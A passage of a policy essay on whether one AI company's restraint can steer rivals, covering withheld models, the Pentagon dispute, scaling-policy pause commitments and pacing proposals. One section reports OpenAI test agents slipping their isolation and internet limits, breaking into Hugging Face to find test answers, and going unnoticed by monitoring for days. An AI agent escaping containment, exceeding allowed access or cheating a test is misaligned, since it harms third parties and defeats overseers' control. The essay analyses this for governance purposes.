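Anthropic therefore had about two weeks before a rival sold a similar model, and defenders had at least three months, probably more than six, before anyone could download one that was consistently as good. Most of the longer delay came from the gap between closed and open-weight models. Selling Mythos Preview to everyone with safeguards might have narrowed that gap but would not have removed it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things, but nobody has tested this explanation properly. If it is right, restricting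 access not only keeps attackers from using the model but also keeps imitators from learning from it.

The delay was useful only if defenders repaired their software in time. A published repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Project Glasswing gave software makers time to find flaws but could not ensure that everyone installed the repairs quickly.

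Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, according to mythos.one, a website about the models. Fable 5 passed dangerous requests to a weaker model, and only trusted partners received Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic was thus no longer trying to keep the general capability from the public, only its dangerous uses.

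### Refusing a customer: the Pentagon

The dispute with the US Defense Department was about how it could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), but it came to depend mainly on Claude in its classified systems. The military used Claude to analyse intelligence in Maven, a system run by the data company Palantir.

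Anthropic accepted lawful military uses except the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes". After months of talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and allowed up to six months for the switch to other suppliers. The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March (TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*).

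Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified systems (Kahn's *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026)). Replacing the software took much longer. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)). In early October the BBC reported, in a story carried by Prensa Libre, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). The change took a little over seven months, about a month longer than Hegseth had allowed. Removing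 Claude took longer than planned because it was built into so many systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

Michael told reporters that soldiers who used Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. The ongoing lawsuit gave him a strong incentive to say this. But he also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. The Pentagon now buys from several companies, so the next supplier to refuse something will be easier to replace.

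Rivals took over the work, but they may not have agreed to the uses Anthropic had refused. Kat Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more. After a consumer backlash in which far more people than usual uninstalled ChatGPT, OpenAI began revising the agreement to clarify the limits on domestic surveillance, according to the trade report *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

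If OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, and Anthropic's stand may have helped to establish those limits. If the limits only repeat what the law already forbids, the Pentagon got what it wanted from OpenAI instead. In either case, the public argument seems to have put pressure on OpenAI, which would not have had to clarify its terms if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's. A company that holds back may therefore have some influence on the terms its replacement accepts.

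Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Courts have disagreed about whether the government could impose it. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

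On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. If the decision stands, a company that refuses a military use may lose much more than the disputed contract, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse too.

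### What one company can and cannot do

No leading developer has withdrawn, so the claim that AI would advance at nearly the same speed without one of them has not been tested directly. The closest evidence is the lag between companies, which suggests that a withdrawal would delay progress by weeks or a few months if the company was level with its main rivals. The delay could be much longer if the company had an ability that nobody else was close to, though Claude Mythos Preview appeared to have such an ability for only 16 days.

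That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Benchmarks measure finished models, and a company may have much better ones it has not released. Recursive self-improvement could widen a leader's lead, which would make its withdrawal matter more. The calculation also leaves out how people would respond. Investors might take one company's withdrawal as a warning about the whole industry, or as a chance to gain its customers.

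Withholding a model takes effect faster than withdrawing from AI development, and a company can choose what to hold back and for how long. But it works only until someone else releases something similar. It is most useful when a short delay gives people time to finish a particular job, such as repairing software, and least useful when the danger comes from the capability existing at all.

Refusing a customer is the easiest kind of restraint for rivals to undo, because they can accept the customer without doing new research. But it is also the only one of these choices whose immediate result doesn't depend on rivals. Anthropic could keep Claude from controlling autonomous weapons even if the Pentagon went to OpenAI, though Anthropic had no say over what other companies' models would do. A refusal may change who does the work but not whether it gets done, so whether it is still worth refusing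 when someone else will accept is partly an ethical question.

If one company holds back, that is unlikely to give interpretability research the extra one or two years that Amodei thinks could be decisive. In the simple model, a company would have to supply a third of the world's progress for its withdrawal to lengthen a two-year wait by one year, and half to lengthen it by two. These figures assume that none of its staff, money or chips would go to a competitor. If some did, the delay would be shorter.

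## How one company is supposed to influence the rest

A company that holds back can probably delay powerful AI by only weeks or months, so the steering claim depends mainly on its ability to influence others. Companies have tried to do this by adopting safety practices that rivals might copy, publishing safety research, lobbying for laws, and setting up unusual governance to make their promises believable. A company has steered its rivals only if it caused them to change what they do, since they might have made the same changes without its example.

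### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its strategy of leading by example a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as proving that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. Rivals will copy a practice only if they can see it, can afford it and have something to gain. They might gain customers or employees who prefer a careful company, or avoid having to explain to a regulator why they can't do what a competitor does.

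The clearest test is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments that Anthropic published in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic wanted its approach to be "exportable", so that other companies could adopt it.

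Other companies soon published similar frameworks. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). In a review of its strategy, Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and says some companies have introduced filters against biological weapons much like its own.

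The order of events fits this account, but there were other influences. ARC Evals, the non-profit group that became METR, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and promoted it to the industry. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was working on one, so it may have started before Anthropic published. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks. The other nine companies in Williams and Freund's count published theirs after the Seoul summit.

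Anthropic's example probably still mattered. The Seoul promises used the same basic idea of setting danger levels in advance and tying safeguards to them, and a government can more easily ask for something that a company is already doing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call the measure impractical. Anthropic probably sped up the adoption of these policies and influenced their design, but companies wrote most of the later ones partly in response to a government request. The law now gives companies another reason to have such a policy. OpenAI has published a separate framework to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union.

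### How much rivals copied

A company can publish a framework similar to another company's without taking on similar obligations. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

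That 54% is a useful test of the race to the top because it includes only things that some AI company had already promised. Two years after Anthropic's first policy, the typical framework scored a third of that. Only G42, in Abu Dhabi, had set up a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. Seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audits. Companies had copied the idea of a framework much more than they had copied one another's stronger provisions. However, these scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises.

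The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers practice, including testing, transparency and research. In July 2026 its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The top three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a four-point scale, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports.

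The weakest category is "existential safety", which includes companies' plans for keeping superintelligence under control. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for it in December 2025. By July 2026 the best grade was only a C−. The lower-ranked companies did not all move towards the leaders either. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI, and some of its graders are well-known critics of the companies, so other experts might have graded more generously. But Stelling and colleagues also ranked Anthropic first. Anthropic does seem to be ahead on safety, but its lead has not caused all the other companies to improve.

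### The promise to pause

The most demanding part of Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, was a promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic would have lost money and customers by pausing, so the promise was a stronger signal than a list of tests.

The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the exception at first covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it so that the company could lower its safeguards if another company was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

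In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. The main reason, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

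Anthropic also described two practical problems. The first was that it was harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. The second problem was that some safeguards may be beyond any single company. Researchers at RAND think that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

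Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It turned the more ambitious ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to delay its own work in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has, or is about to have, an AI that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
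- **Every competitor is careful.** If all the developers with such systems can make that case, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, but it did not promise to delay in order to do so.

Neither condition for delay is likely to hold often. Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of its public rivals for only about 16 days, and the other condition fails if even one competitor is careless. In a close race against a careless competitor, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider it. Close races are also the most dangerous kind in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when the teams know one another's capabilities.

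OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on those of its rivals. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

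These conditions limit how far a company can weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on its least careful rival. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41. Other companies with the same clause could follow, and each could truthfully call itself safer than the worst. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is on sale, another may add little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively if companies measure risk against their competitors.

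The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Companies may therefore copy each other when they weaken commitments as well as when they strengthen them. OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic widened its exception. This timing does not prove that OpenAI was copying Anthropic, but much of the evidence that it did so in 2023 is also timing. Williams and Freund worry that others will use the 2026 revision as an excuse.

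Williams and Freund, in an analysis published with the research group GovAI, disliked the revision at first but then changed their minds. They doubted that Anthropic would actually have paused, and thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also welcomed its new reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models it uses only internally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

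Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, but the revision is evidence against the claim that developers can steer AI. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise because of what its rivals might do, so on that question they influenced Anthropic more than it influenced them.

### Sharing safety research

Research spreads more easily than promises, because a rival can use a published method without agreeing with the company that invented it. This makes the world safer only if the method removes more danger than it adds by speeding up AI.

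In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI on human preferences. They wanted AI to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. In their method, people compare pairs of the AI's attempts at a task, and a second model learns to predict which attempt they will prefer. The AI then trains to get high scores from the second model. The leading developers all came to use this method or a descendant of it, and it made language models more polite and less willing to help with crimes. It also turned them from awkward text predictors into products like ChatGPT, which led Google to declare its "code red".

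Safety methods can also spread to companies that American laws don't cover. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called "constitutional AI", which replaces many of the human judgements in training with a model's own, guided by a written list of principles. DeepSeek used a version of it to train its V3 model in 2024, but experts still gave the company a failing grade for safety.

It is hard to know what rivals would have discovered for themselves. In October 2023 Anthropic published a method for breaking down a language model's internal activity into features that people can understand, and in 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the same approach to larger models. But another group of researchers had published similar results a few weeks before Anthropic did, so the idea would probably have spread anyway.

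Amodei thinks that good safety research needs powerful models. He says that slowing down in 2023, when models were much weaker, to study the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but they don't have to work for the company that builds them. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, study models that other organisations develop, but they depend on those organisations for access.

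### Lobbying for laws

A law could address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because the law would also bind careless companies. Lobbying counts as steering if it leads lawmakers to pass a law they would not have passed otherwise.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He wants large developers to be required to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Fines for broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less.

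Anthropic's contribution to California's 2025 AI law is uncertain. In 2024 the company asked for changes to a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then cautiously supported it, but the governor vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote the milder bill that became law in 2025. Anthropic endorsed that bill, which made it harder to argue that no frontier company could operate under such a law. But the endorsement came only five days before the legislature passed the bill, and the law mostly required things that Anthropic and its main rivals were already doing.

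Rivals also lobby. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. That month it also acknowledged that discussions about safety had not yet made much progress at the federal level.

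Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that if Anthropic really saw the problem as one of collective action, it should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so. He wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for four kinds of risk and the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable danger. He compares this to how the United States regulates aircraft.

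Amodei also writes that other companies have been moving toward positions that Anthropic took earlier. If so, part of the reason may be Claude Mythos Preview, which he considers proof that AI has become strategically important. That would support the case for working at the frontier of AI, because Anthropic could demonstrate the danger only by building the model. But OpenAI was so close behind that lawmakers would soon have had similar evidence without Anthropic.

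### Companies that tie their own hands

Company leaders who sincerely put safety first may still change their minds, and their investors want a return. Several AI companies have therefore tried to restrict their own future choices.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If every developer kept such a promise, a close race could end in cooperation.

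OpenAI has kept competing, even though Amodei said in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one to two years away. It could argue that Anthropic is not ahead, does not share its values or is wrong about the date. The promise is weak because OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and a company in a race will rarely conclude that a rival is both safer and ahead.

OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023. A non-profit then controlled the business, and its board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. In the following days, according to press reports, the board asked Amodei whether he would take over and merge the two companies, and he declined. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than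 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

A law firm that reviewed these events found that the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. But the board's legal power to remove him was of little use when the staff and the main investor could rebuild the company elsewhere. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, later wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

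In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission as well as its profits. It also removed the caps on investors' profits, which had limited the first investors to 100 times their money. OpenAI's non-profit received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also got OpenAI to agree that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. OpenAI had proposed in 2024 that the non-profit give up control, but it dropped that plan after critics and the two attorneys general objected. Outside pressure may have done more to preserve OpenAI's founding purpose than the structure its founders designed.

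Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company that can elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Stelling and colleagues found no other clear oversight body outside a board of directors at the 12 companies they studied. Under the 2026 policy, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that someone else would do it anyway, citing the risks from other companies' models to justify going ahead with its own. The Trust can also demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

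But Anthropic only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself, not get its approval, so the Trust had no formal veto over dropping the promise to pause. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The arrangement has not yet faced a crisis like OpenAI's.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project that then used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and publicly promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work on Maven. In February 2025 Google removed the promise. Hassabis and a colleague explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies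 should lead.

The promise had lasted nearly seven years and had probably kept Google out of some military work, but Google could easily delete it. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 its rivals Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses.

### When OpenAI lost control of its own agents

All these forms of influence assume that a company can at least control its own AI. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to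 look for answers to the test.

METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company.

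OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm three days later, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after they first broke in. It told the public the next day and later published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently.

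The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of less severe incidents across all the major AI companies, and Amodei admits that Anthropic has had some. The OpenAI incident is therefore evidence about the industry as well as the company, though it happened in a test with reduced safeguards, not in a product on sale.

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also extended its monitoring to many more of its experiments, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A rival that skipped this step could use that computing power for something else, so competition could make such precautions hard to keep up.

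The slowdown was short. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest danger level in its framework. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 September, 27 days after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first Critical model.

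OpenAI's commitment to safety work is also in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI went further than its earlier policy and argued that developers should have to document the safety of this kind of frontier training before continuing it.

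The incident seems to have influenced a rival more quickly than any company's good example had. Amodei cited the incident and recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for deciding that the whole industry must slow down. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic had hoped in its 2023 policy that danger thresholds would produce this kind of agreement about risk, but an accident did more to produce it.

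### What a seat at the frontier costs

The best argument for taking part is that only a company at the frontier could have done some of these things. Anthropic showed that a developer could add filters against help with biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost, and still sell its models. A think tank could recommend such filters but could not prove that customers would accept them. A company with valuable models also gets more attention from governments, and if a careful one disappeared, the remaining developers would be less careful on average.

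Critics reply that each new company also brings money and talent into the field and adds a competitor. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and they founded OpenAI with others that year. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly over concerns about safety, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. Musk launched xAI in 2023. These three attempts to put AI in better hands added three frontier developers. In the earlier example of six equal developers, the sixth brings powerful AI about five months closer, or less if its staff and chips would otherwise have gone to the other five.

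Anthropic tried to limit this effect at first. It trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for research, then released it in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. It later began to compete for the most capable model, and in September 2025 it raised $13 billion in one funding round. Its leaders can argue that influence requires commercial success, but that success also makes Anthropic a rival that OpenAI and Google have to keep up with.

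A simple calculation helps compare the two effects. Suppose a typical developer's powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful company's has a 10% chance. Five typical developers are already racing, and the careful company would be the sixth, with the same chance of finishing first as each of the others. The table gives the overall chance of disaster, which is 20% if the careful company stays out.

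| If the careful company joins | Rivals ignore its example | Rivals copy half of its extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Its arrival does not make anyone hurry | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| Everyone hurries, adding 3 points to each developer's risk | 21.3% | 17.2% |

These numbers are invented, but the comparison helps explain why copying matters so much. If other developers copy the company's safety practices, its joining the race lowers the risk even if everyone hurries somewhat more. Without copying, the company's greater safety helps only in the one case in six where it wins, and a modest increase in haste would cancel that benefit.

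Rivals have copied frameworks, tests and some affordable filters, but not the best provisions in one another's frameworks. The leading companies have also all backed away from promising to pause on their own. Copying has worked best where a safeguard cost little or governments asked for it, so a careful company's example is likely to matter least for expensive safeguards that its rivals are free to refuse.

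## What it would take for rival companies to slow down together

Few safeguards would hurt an AI company's business as much as slowing down, so its rivals are unlikely to slow down just because it does. But the companies might still slow down together. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers said they wanted to slow AI enough for safety work to keep up.

To slow down together, rival companies need a shared measure of progress, a limit, and a way to check that everyone keeps to it. They also need legal permission to make a deal with competitors, and some protection against countries that don't join. If nobody can check the limit, companies will be tempted to cheat, and if only American companies keep to it, they may lose their lead to China.

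### From "untenable" to "we must slow the pace"

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing all frontier AI development if that becomes necessary, but it does not ask anyone to slow down.

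The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The signatories promised nothing, but each developer's best choice in the restraint game depends on what it expects the other to do, so learning that the rival's chief scientist is also worried is useful.

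In September, Amodei went further and wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

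He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

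Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The other two depend on its rivals and on governments.

Eight months earlier, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". His position changed less than that phrase suggests. In January he already wanted democracies to use chip controls to gain a lead and to spend part of it on building carefully. In September he still wanted to keep the American lead and still did not offer to slow Anthropic down alone. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and expected progress to "still seem fast".

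His view of what other people might agree to did change, though. In January he expected rival companies to carry on and saw no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop. In September he asked those companies to agree on limits and wanted democracies to at least try talking to those governments.

His two reasons, faster progress and a frightening accident, make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't answer his January objection that it was impossible because others would not join and nobody could make them. The best defence of his change of mind is that if every developer comes to see a race as more dangerous, each needs less trust in the others before it makes sense to hold back. That is a reason to think a deal has become easier, but it doesn't show that one is achievable.

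The other leaders were broadly sympathetic. Hassabis had already said in January that he would welcome a slightly slower pace if companies could coordinate it. A Google researcher who signed the July statement listed him among prominent supporters of having the ability to slow down. Musk signed a White House safety accord for xAI on 29 September, as did Amodei for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI.

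Altman and Brockman gave OpenAI's fullest answer on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published another long essay, this time asking for a law to slow frontier AI. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story, they proposed a cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as it grew more confident in its safety methods. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares human goals, if it were far beyond their understanding. OpenAI's 2023 statement had already suggested limiting how fast capabilities grow. The new proposal was less specific than Amodei's and did not mention a role for government.

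### Measuring progress

To agree on a limit, rival companies must first decide what to limit. Compute is the obvious candidate, but a fixed limit on it would constrain AI capabilities less as algorithms improve.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss instead. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how well it learned to do this. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards successful attempts.

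To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

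OpenAI published its own loss figures on 22 November. According to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), they were 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 and 0.73 for an unreleased model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most developers do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the unreleased model about 48%.

Pachocki thinks that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. If so, tracking loss should provide warning of them even when nobody knows which test to run. Loss would also remain useful if AI systems took over most of the research, because it measures what the research produces rather than the number of people or chips used. He acknowledged that publishing loss figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought it more urgent to establish shared safety measures.

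Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one company counts 100 tokens in the passage and the other counts 130, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing the total by the number of characters removes the difference, and several OpenAI employees quickly replied that this adjustment would not be hard.

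In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of a limit based on loss.

The most obvious problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models have nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have blocked hardly any of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

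Pachocki had conceded this point in his post, which is why he wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". The disagreement is about how much those other measurements should count.

Kaplan also thinks a company could deliberately worsen its model's loss while losing almost no capability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of 0, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite.

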